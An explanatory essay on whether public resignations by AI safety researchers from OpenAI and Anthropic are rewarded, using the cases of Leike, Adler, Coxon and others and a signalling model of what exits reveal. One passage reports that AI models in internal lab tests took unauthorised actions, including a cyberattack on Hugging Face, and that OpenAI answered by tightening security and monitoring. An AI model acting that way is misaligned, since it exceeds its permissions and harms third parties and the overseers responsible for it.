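# Do public resignations pay? Rewards and costs for AI safety researchers who leave frontier labs

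## What a public exit is and why its price matters

A public exit is a resignation in which the employee publicly criticizes the employer or warns about its work. Since 2024, a number of people have made public exits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some told the press or posted on the social platform X that their former employer was careless. Others said the whole industry was heading for catastrophe. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that such resignations are "not uncommon" in the industry, and most of the criticism has fallen on OpenAI.

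A resignation seems to carry more weight than an opinion column because the person has given up a well-paid job to make the point. Critics answer that people who resign publicly also gain attention, standing, funding and a welcome among the labs' opponents. If those gains offset the losses, the resignation may prove very little.

### Public exits, quiet exits, dismissals and reports to an authority

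In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, left within days of each other. Ilya Sutskever, also the company's chief scientist, wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can). Jan Leike, the head of alignment (keeping AI systems to human goals), wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

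Leike's exit was public, while Sutskever's was a quiet exit, meaning a departure without public criticism, whatever the leaver privately thinks. Sutskever's private view is hard to guess. According to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he had reportedly been a driving force behind the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he had not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. A quiet leaver may be content, tactful, or bound by the non-disparagement agreement that some leavers sign, a promise not to criticise the former employer, so silence does not necessarily mean approval.

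An exit can become public some time after the person leaves. Steven Adler, a safety lead at OpenAI, left late in 2024 but only announced it in January 2025, in a post that called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". A farewell on X counts as a public exit only if it includes a criticism or a warning. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes four departures from one week of February 2026 as "loud quitting", including those of Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, but both men posted friendly goodbyes that contained neither.

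Musk gave the impression that he had pushed the two out, which would make their departures closer to dismissals. Dismissals belong in a separate class because the employee did not choose to leave, so losing the pay is not evidence of what he or she believes. The question is instead why the employer dismissed the person, which the two sides often dispute. According to Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it described as their handling of sensitive material, and denied that raising safety problems was a factor. OpenAI also fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister over alleged sexual discrimination, according to Tech Brew, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. She denies the allegation. She had earlier opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT.

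A whistleblower, in the strict sense, takes evidence of wrongdoing to an authority such as a regulator, often in confidence and often while still in the job. The law may protect that person from retaliation, and in some fields it provides for a reward. Someone who makes a public exit addresses everybody and need not allege that anyone broke the law. Journalists blur the two. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, a "whistleblower", but Coxon made his case in a thread on X that alleged irresponsibility and mentioned no illegal act.

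### Seven exits

Most of the evidence on whether researchers gain or lose by resigning publicly comes from seven departures. In the most recent, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He argued that AI companies should learn from how nuclear power plants operate, with layers of backup and slow planning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

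| Leaver | Lab and date | Work there | Main complaint | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | Products had come before safety | Goldman and Kahn |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Governance researcher | Weak commitment to safety inside the company | Nolan |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, late 2024; announced January 2025 | Safety lead for product launches and long-term systems | A race to AGI that no lab can run safely | Nolan |
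| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Senior safety researcher | A world "in peril", and pressure to set aside what matters most | Tech Brew |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT | Tech Brew |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Both labs are racing to superintelligence | Coxon |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, reported October 2026 | Had led transparency work on the safety team | Trial and error where the stakes demand more care | Constantin |

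"Safety researcher" is a loose label for this group. Coxon spent three years helping to make models capable. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Hitzig was a research scientist whose objection concerned advertising and users' trust. Robinson's title varies by outlet. Yicai's headline calls him head of OpenAI's safety systems team, but *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Deccan Chronicle, says he led the team's transparency work. The narrower description fits better with the account of OpenAI's spokesperson, who said he had been responsible for policy planning and had worked on system cards, the documents in which a lab describes a new model's tests and risks.

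These differences matter because a person's job determines what they could have seen. A pretraining researcher knows firsthand how fast models are improving and how colleagues talk about it, but may know much less about how the company decides whether a finished model is safe to release.

### The labs, the pay and the people around them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The labs most often named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training at that level takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, so a researcher who falls out with one lab has only a handful of comparable employers left.

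Labs pay their staff a salary and usually promise them shares, which vest, or become the employee's own, in stages. On a common four-year schedule in the technology industry, a quarter of the shares vest at the end of the first year and the rest vest in equal monthly portions. If an employee on that schedule was promised shares worth $4 million when granted and resigns after eighteen months, she has earned $1.5 million and normally forfeits the other $2.5 million. If the company has tripled in value in the meantime, the forfeited shares are worth $7.5 million.

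Growth on that scale is plausible at these companies. Nolan reported that when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. A listing also makes shares easier to sell. Staff of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, so people who leave shortly before a listing may be giving up equity just before they could turn it into money. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, according to Mills.

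The rewards, if they exist, come mostly from outside the lab. The safety community consists of the researchers, funders, nonprofits and forums concerned with severe risks from AI, and many of its members work at the labs. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. The critic network consists of those in the safety community who publicly oppose how the labs act, along with allied campaigners and journalists. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier training, clearly belongs to it. An Anthropic employee who studies how to control dangerous models belongs to the safety community but probably not to the critic network.

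A research nonprofit might hire a good scientist who left quietly as readily as one who left with a warning, but a campaign against the labs has much more use for the one who gave a warning.

### What a price can tell an observer

Suppose a tenant breaks her lease, forfeits a $3,000 deposit and tells the neighbours that the building's wiring is dangerous. Tenants complain for many reasons, and complaining is free, but few would give up $3,000 over a fear they did not have. Her departure is a costly signal, an act that is informative because people without the relevant belief or knowledge would find it too expensive.

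Now suppose that a rival landlord offers $3,000 in free rent to anyone who moves out of that building and denounces it. The tenant may still be sincere, but a neighbour who just wanted to move could now say the same thing and lose nothing, and listeners have no easy way to tell them apart. The net cost is therefore what matters, meaning what the leaver expects to lose by a public exit minus what they expect to gain. If the free rent were worth only $500, the tenant's net cost would still be $2,500, but with the full $3,000 it is zero.

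The expected reward, meaning the gain a leaver could foresee when deciding, matters more than the gain that actually came, though it is much harder to observe. If the tenant heard of the rival's offer only after she had moved, she decided to move expecting to bear the full loss, and the offer doesn't change what her decision revealed. The same is true of a researcher who resigns expecting obscurity and then attracts television coverage.

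The tenant would have lost her $3,000 deposit even if she had moved out silently, so the loss shows how badly she wanted to leave but is weaker evidence about the wiring. Researchers who leave quietly also forfeit their unvested shares. Only some of the drawbacks of a public exit, such as a legal dispute or a former employer's hostility, come from the criticism itself, as do some of the rewards. To determine what the warning adds to the departure, an observer has to compare a public exit with a quiet one, as well as with staying.

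The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how informative a public exit is. It is how many times more probable the exit is if the lab has a serious problem than if it has none. At a ratio of one, the exit is equally likely either way, so it carries no information. Rewards for leaving publicly can push the ratio down towards one, but their existence doesn't show that a particular leaver is lying.

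### Sincerity, conduct and danger

People who cite a resignation as evidence may be arguing that the leaver is sincere, that the lab has acted badly, or that the danger the leaver fears is real. A researcher can be sincere but wrong about the danger, and the danger can be real even if the lab followed every rule. What a researcher gives up by leaving bears most directly on sincerity, because it is evidence of what they believe. To conclude that the lab acted badly, an observer must also assume that the researcher was in a position to see its conduct and judged it fairly. Concluding that the danger is real also requires confidence in the researcher's forecast, on a question that divides experts.

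The people who left do not all make the same claim. Hitzig's concern was OpenAI's conduct. The company had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and she predicted that commercial incentives would weaken that promise. Her argument doesn't depend on whether AI threatens humanity. Adler's concern was danger, which he thought could arise without bad intentions on the lab's part. He argued that even a lab that truly wants to develop AGI responsibly comes under pressure from rivals that cut corners. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but still judged that the company was failing to take the care he believed necessary.

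Coxon made several kinds of claim in a short thread, which he posted on Tuesday 8 September 2026, judging by the date in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, he said, while people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would behave as well. He also reported that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. His sincerity matters a great deal for this last claim because he was describing what he had heard. If he is honest and did not misunderstand his colleagues, it is probably true.

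Two of those colleagues backed him within a day or so, without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, the head of another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their posts support Coxon's testimony, but they also limit what his sacrifice can prove, because people who stay evidently fear the technology too. His lost equity can help show that he also believed it was wrong to keep working at the lab, where Hubinger and Marks have so far stayed.

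What a researcher gives up by leaving hardly matters when outsiders can check the accusation about conduct. Robinson pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. The public already knew that models in internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI answered Robinson that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Whether that is enough depends on the incidents and the fixes, and this would be just as true if Robinson had been paid to leave. What the researcher gives up matters more for a statement like Leike's, that he had been at odds with the leadership over the company's core priorities "for quite some time", because few people outside the company could have checked it.

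A researcher who resigns over the danger of AI adds one more opinion to the many that others have voiced while giving up little. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified a loss of human control. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have disputed that capability and safety conflict, arguing that more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. A researcher who gives up a fortune to disagree with them shows how strongly he disagrees, but whether he is right depends on how the models behave.

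## Who says that public exits are rewarded, and what they claim

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew public doubt within days, for several reasons. Some suspect that people who leave this way gain status, money or a new career. Others say that campaigners stage the exits, that the leavers held their views before they joined a lab, or that warnings of doom are good for the labs' business. Critics often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. Only the first concerns what people gain or lose by resigning publicly.

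### Reward

A pretraining researcher is one of many well-paid employees unknown to the public. If he resigns with a warning, journalists call him, and nonprofits in a cause with wealthy donors might like to hire him. Nobody needs to promise him anything, because he has seen what happened to people who left before him. If that prospect outweighs the pay and shares he would give up, a researcher with no particular fear of AI could also gain by resigning with a warning.

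In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) comes close to arguing that public exits are rewarded. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, a project to build AGI outside the big companies, so he has his own stake in how the public sees the technology. He points out that Coxon told *Time* he was inspired by the AI Futures Project, the group Daniel Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI, and hoped to do similar work explaining the next few years to the public. Goertzel concludes that Coxon's agenda is advocacy.

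That conclusion is about Coxon's aims. To argue that he stood to gain, a critic would still have to show that he expected the work to be worth more to him than the Anthropic shares he forfeited. A person frightened of AI would also want the job anyway, whereas a researcher who thought the danger imaginary would probably find it tedious. It would tempt an opportunist only if it came with money or fame. Coxon had no such job to announce when he resigned. He said only that he was leaving the industry altogether, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

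### Coordination

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, suggested in September 2026 that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Long before Coxon left, Sacks had made a broader charge, which Roytburg (2025) sums up in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* as a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to brainwash the public. A few weeks earlier, his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan had described an AI safety lobby angry about its lost influence (Fortune, 2025).

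*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that a researcher named Parker Thayer saw Coxon's thread as the start of a sophisticated, well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". It also quotes Elon Musk's reply on X, in which he called the reaction to Coxon a "psy op (for lack of a better term)" whose groundwork went back a long time, and said the thread had only triggered it.

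Thayer looked at who spread the thread in its first minutes, when attention most affects X's algorithm, and found accounts belonging to people who warn of extinction from AI. He argued that these people and the AI companies belong to overlapping funding networks. The funders he named were Coefficient Giving, through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gives away his money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is partly funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the thread appeared so close to the introduction of a radical AI bill.

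Wang (2026) makes a similar case at greater length in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. He alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Wang says the movement made use of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems, the July letter from lab employees, and Coxon's resignation.

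Much of Wang's evidence concerns the letter, which two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through their past jobs and donations. One, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for one of the movement's grant-makers. The other, Steven Adler, left OpenAI in 2024. Wang reports that Adler donated to a political committee whose money comes largely from a group that Anthropic funds.

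These links show that people who worry about AI know one another, share funders and organise, which few of them would deny. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were also recruiting online content creators to spread warnings. It described a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to present the risk of extinction. But recruiting people to talk about a danger is very different from arranging for an employee to resign over it.

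Campaigners might publicise a decision that a researcher has already made, or they might persuade him to resign or plan the resignation with him from the start. In the first case, their help would explain why the warning spread so far, but it would not change what he lost or why he left. In the second, observers should not treat each exit as an independent judgement, since the same few organisers could be behind several of them. Quick reposts and shared funders are compatible with either case. Neither case reduces what he loses by leaving, unless the campaigners also offered him something.

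Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted his thread. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to spread the thread, which Lambert considers normal practice. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, and Lambert grants that the whole thing looked like a well-executed campaign.

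He decides against that reading mainly because nobody involved, including Coxon, seems to have known how far the thread would spread. This is some evidence, but people who plan a campaign can also be surprised by its success. His view carries some weight because he disagrees with Coxon on the main question. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, yet he describes Coxon as genuine and well-intentioned.

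The thread's reach can also be explained without a campaign. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so Coxon had a more receptive audience than Jan Leike did in 2024. He also draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. The alarm also followed party lines less neatly than Thayer's theory predicts, as the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days.

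Musk and Sacks have interests of their own. Musk's xAI competes with both of the labs that Coxon criticised. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, according to Fortune (2025). But Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mentions another AI company in Craft's portfolio, which serves federal contractors. Strict rules on AI could cost both men money. Like a leaver's hope of a new career, that is a reason to check what they say, but it does not make them wrong.

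### Prior conviction

Goertzel's main argument, however, is that Coxon interpreted everything he saw inside the labs through beliefs he already held. He says the press presented Coxon as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed. Goertzel calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who was already close to effective altruism before he worked at a frontier lab, and who reportedly held a scholarship from one of the movement's main funders. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the same movement, has for years encouraged people to take jobs at the leading labs and change them from within. Goertzel concedes that this is not a stupid idea.

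If Goertzel is right, Coxon's exit is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone who was sure in 2022 that the labs were gambling with people's lives might have said so in 2026 whatever he saw there, so the likelihood ratio would be close to one. Coxon would still have given up just as much by leaving, and his sincerity would be easier to believe, because a man who has held a belief for years probably did not invent it for an audience. Goertzel himself says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

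A long-held belief does not explain why Coxon left when he did. He worked for three years on making models more capable, so either something changed his mind about staying or, as Goertzel suspects, he had been waiting until a resignation would have the most effect. Only evidence from before he left, such as what he told friends while still at OpenAI, could show which is true.

The people best placed to notice a problem also often have earlier convictions about it. A food inspector may have worried about hygiene before applying for the job, but readers would still consider her report, giving more weight to the rats she photographed than to her general feeling that restaurants are dirty. Similarly, Coxon's earlier convictions are a stronger reason to doubt his forecast of catastrophe than his account of what executives say in private, although he may have heard fear in ambiguous remarks because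 he expected it.

Lambert, who raises nearly the opposite worry, thinks that many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch, and that living among colleagues with a "religious energy" distorts how they understand technical progress. On this view, people become alarmed inside the lab because of their colleagues, not because of anything they discover. Lambert's and Goertzel's accounts can't both be the main explanation of Coxon's fear, but either would make that fear weaker evidence that the danger is real.

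### Marketing

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Frightened legislators may then require a licence to build such systems, and only rich companies can afford to comply. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Ough reports that critics apply this reasoning to the reaction to Coxon. They argue that public worry keeps investment coming and leads to rules so expensive to follow that no newcomer can challenge Anthropic or OpenAI.

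In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, the media critic Jarvis (2026) uses the word "doomers" only for the technologists who build AI. He writes that they claim their technology could doom humankind, then argue that this is why they should have unfettered control over it. Sacks directed the accusation at Anthropic, writing in October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

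Sacks later explained his objection on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, saying that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell advanced chips abroad. He allowed that the company's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group. This concession is considerable because, if Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings, the warnings are not a sales technique, though the company's proposals may still be bad policy.

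Anthropic's leaders reject the charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that he had heard, secondhand, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that his proposals would slow down the frontier companies. That answers part of the criticism, since a company trying to entrench itself would not normally ask for limits on itself. But a leading company can also gain from a slowdown if the companies behind it are held back even more.

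Coxon told Mills that he had no reason to inflate Anthropic's valuation because he had left before his shares vested. He had also just accused the company of irresponsible conduct as it prepared to list on the stock market, which someone trying to promote it would be unlikely to do.

Even if the labs do profit from fear, a former employee who has given up his shares does not. The marketing claim casts more doubt on executives and staff who issue warnings while they still own part of the company. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Thayer's version of the coordination claim. Investors in Anthropic would lose a great deal if Democrats did regulate AI into oblivion, so a critic who holds both views has to explain why those investors would pay for the campaign.

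### How people at the labs answered Coxon

Several people still working at the labs publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote "Jacob is correct here" in the post that gave his estimate of the risk of extinction. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, Stanciuc reports. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

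In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) thinks the thread spread so widely because colleagues agreed with it. The post reports that at OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two members of the safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. The companies' responses, also reported in the post, were more guarded. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

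None of the four claims easily explains away this support. Hubinger and Benton had not resigned, so they could not have been rewarded for leaving, and reposts by friendly accounts cannot make a thread match what senior staff believe. But the colleagues are not fully independent witnesses, because many belong to the same safety community as Coxon and may have learned their fears from the same people and books. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of the mood inside the labs, which they can observe, than of the probability of extinction, which nobody can observe.

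Amodei also appears to have agreed with Coxon. According to paddo, he told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The quotation is secondhand, but it fits what Amodei said elsewhere that weekend. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

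The two men still differed over what to do. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In an essay published the day before the reported CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo notes, Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis but defended Anthropic's decision to keep building, over which Coxon had resigned.

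## How a reward changes what an exit tells an observer

How much a reward weakens the evidence a public exit provides depends on the reward's size relative to what the leaver gives up. A simple model shows how the two combine.

### One researcher's decision

A hypothetical researcher can either resign with a public warning or keep silent. Her concern, v, is the most she would give up, in millions of dollars, to give the warning. She expects a public exit to cost her C and bring her a reward of R, so her net cost is K = C − R. She leaves publicly if v is greater than K.

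Researchers at the same lab differ in how much they have seen and how easily they worry. Suppose v follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of researchers are within $1 million of the average. The average v is 2 at a lab with a serious problem and 0 at a sound lab, so half the researchers at a sound lab have a negative v and would criticise their employer only if somebody paid them. Before anyone leaves, an observer puts the chance of a serious problem at 20 percent.

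If a public exit costs $3 million and brings no reward, K is 3. At a lab with a serious problem, the researcher's concern exceeds 3 only if it is more than one standard deviation above the average, which has a probability of 15.9 percent. At a sound lab, it has to be more than three standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of 0.135 percent. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or about 118.

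If 20 percent of labs have a serious problem, as the observer assumes, then 200 of every 1,000 do. With one such researcher at each lab, about 32 leave publicly from those 200 labs and about one leaves from the 800 sound labs. About 32 of the 33 exits come from labs with a problem, so seeing a public exit raises the observer's estimate from 20 percent to about 97 percent.

If each researcher expects a reward of $2 million, K falls to 1. About 168 researchers then leave labs that have a problem and 127 leave sound labs, so only 57 percent of exits come from labs with a problem. If the reward covers the whole $3 million, 195 researchers leave labs with a problem and 400 leave sound labs, and the share drops to 33 percent.

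| Expected reward | Net cost K | Leave publicly if there is a problem | Leave publicly if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a problem after an exit | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 15.9% | 0.135% | 118 | 97% | 17% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 84.1% | 15.9% | 5.3 | 57% | 4.5% |
| $3 million | Zero | 97.7% | 50% | 1.95 | 33% | 1% |

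A reward of $1 million would still leave the chance of a problem at 85 percent, so a critic can't dismiss an exit just by showing that the leaver gained something. Even when the reward covers the whole loss, the exit is still evidence of a problem, because a worried researcher is more likely to leave than a contented one. The ratio of those two probabilities comes close to one only when the reward far exceeds the loss, as at $5 million, where it is 1.02.

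These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how concern varies inside a frontier lab. The ratio of 118 is especially fragile because it holds only if almost nobody at a sound lab would give up $3 million to denounce it. If one researcher in a hundred would denounce a sound lab no matter how much money they gave up, perhaps because of a grudge, the ratio falls to about 15 and the chance of a problem after an exit falls to 79 percent.

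The ratio also applies only to a researcher the observer had in mind beforehand. Suppose a sound lab employs 1,000 such researchers who decide independently. Even at a net cost of $3 million, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one leaves with a warning. The news that somebody has left therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35. Real colleagues influence one another, but an observer should still ask how many people could have left publicly and how many did.

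### What silence shows

Rewards also change what an observer can conclude from researchers' silence, whether they stay or leave quietly. If speaking costs $3 million, most worried researchers keep silent, so one researcher's silence lowers the observer's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 20 to 17 percent. If speaking costs nothing on balance, a researcher who keeps silent probably isn't worried, and the estimate drops to about 1 percent.

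Someone who believes that public exits are rewarded should take some reassurance from the many lab employees who have not made one. Anyone who thinks such exits are ruinous can reply that this silence proves very little. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the leavers because speaking carries little risk and also dismiss their colleagues' silence because speaking is dangerous.

Silence is less reassuring if some people are unable to speak. A researcher may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, or may need the job to keep a visa. Suppose that half of all researchers are in that position, whatever they think of the lab, and that the others lose nothing on balance by speaking. The chance of a problem after one researcher's silence is then about 15 percent instead of 1 percent, while the evidence from an exit does not change. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006)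 derives the same pattern for good deeds in general. When people may have a hidden excuse for doing nothing, inaction brings less stigma, but those who act earn as much honour as before.

### Why giving something up is informative

The idea that a costly act can reveal a hidden quality comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the paper's model, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Spence uses an example to explain why education would reveal anything about productivity if it teaches nothing useful.

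Suppose less productive applicants are worth 1 to an employer and more productive applicants are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least e units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant nets 2 − e if she meets the requirement and 1 if she doesn't study, so she doesn't study when e is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − e/2 if he meets the requirement, so he does when e is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups completely.

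Adding a scholarship to Spence's example can stop education from working as a signal. With a requirement of 1.5 units, a less productive applicant ends up with 0.5 if she studies and 1 if she doesn't. But if a charity gives a scholarship worth more than 0.5 to everyone who meets the requirement, she studies too, and the employer can no longer distinguish the groups. Spence similarly notes that when education raises productivity a great deal compared with its cost, everybody invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal.

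Spence requires that a signal cost less to people who have the hidden quality, and he counts psychological costs along with money. Forfeited shares are worth as much to a frightened researcher as to a contented one, but resigning costs the frightened researcher less overall because it frees him from work he believes is dangerous.

A researcher who has already sold shares for $20 million may find it easier to give up another $3 million than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings would, even if the colleague is more worried. An observer who knows only the sum forfeited will overestimate the richer researcher's concern.

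Employers in Spence's model hire repeatedly, learn how productive each recruit is, and correct their beliefs about education. Observers of the labs get less feedback, because public exits are few and it may take years to learn whether a lab had a serious problem, if anyone ever does. Observers can therefore remain too trusting or too cynical about leavers for a long time.

### Expected and actual rewards

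The R in the model is the reward the researcher expects when she decides. Suppose Anna and Ben each forfeit $3 million. Anna expects nothing in return, but a publisher and a foundation later pay her $3 million. Ben expects $3 million from the same sources but receives nothing. Anna's exit has a likelihood ratio of 118, and Ben's has one of 1.95. An outsider who judged them by what they earned afterwards would wrongly trust Ben more than Anna.

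One leaver's windfall can change what the next exit tells an observer. Ben may expect $3 million because he saw Anna's windfall, so their exits can provide very different evidence even if they have the same losses and gains.

Rewards are also uncertain. A 10 percent chance of a $10 million career is worth $1 million to a researcher who is indifferent to risk, and less to a cautious one. The rewards that a few famous leavers received therefore overstate what most people could expect.

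Observers can't see what reward a researcher expected. Suppose that 90 percent of researchers expect no reward and 10 percent expect one that covers the full $3 million. The chance that there is a problem, given an exit, then falls from 97 to 54 percent, because the 10 percent who expect to lose nothing leave much more readily and account for two-thirds of exits. Evidence about what a particular leaver expected is therefore valuable, because it can let observers assess that person's exit separately instead of relying on the average for the whole group.

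*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models mixtures of this kind. People in the model differ in what they would do if nobody were watching and in how easily they can do more to impress an audience. As the stakes rise, an action reveals more about the second trait and less about the first. In the model, showing an action to more observers can also make it less informative to those already watching. A resignation letter that only a lab's directors will read offers little chance of fame, so the directors may learn more from it than from the same letter on a newspaper's front page.

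An organisation may hire leavers because their exits show integrity, but the more reliably it does so, the more attractive a public exit becomes to people who mainly want the job. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2020) shows, in a linear model of such decisions, that the organisation chooses more accurately if it commits to giving the evidence less weight than it seems to deserve. This commitment is hard to keep because underweighting the evidence always looks like a mistake at the moment of hiring.

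### How rewards spoil a good deed

Bénabou and Tirole argue that a reward can drive people away as well as attract them, an effect the simple model leaves out. They assume that people do good deeds for three reasons: they care about the cause, they want the payment, and they want others to think them generous and not greedy. Observers see the deed but have to guess the mix of motives. An unpaid deed is good evidence of public spirit. Payment weakens that evidence by attracting people who care more about money, and some public-spirited people then stay away because they don't want to be mistaken for them.

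Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent agreed when offered about $7, and 53 percent agreed when they could give the money to a charity. Among men, 28 percent agreed without payment and 37 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women cared more than the men about appearing compassionate.

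A career after leaving a frontier lab is a very different reward from a few dollars for giving blood, but it could plausibly cause a similar reluctance. A conscientious researcher who doesn't want to seem motivated by the reward might leave quietly, while a less scrupulous colleague speaks publicly. Public exits would then be less informative, both because the reward attracts less scrupulous researchers and because it deters conscientious ones. A quiet exit would also be weaker evidence that the researcher was content.

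Under the theory, a leaver can receive some reward without looking greedy. Observers' view of a deed changes most sharply where it turns from a net loss into a net profit, which Bénabou and Tirole place at the point where the reward equals the value of what the person gives up to take part. Someone who forfeits $3 million in shares and then accepts a modest salary at a nonprofit is still well short of that point.

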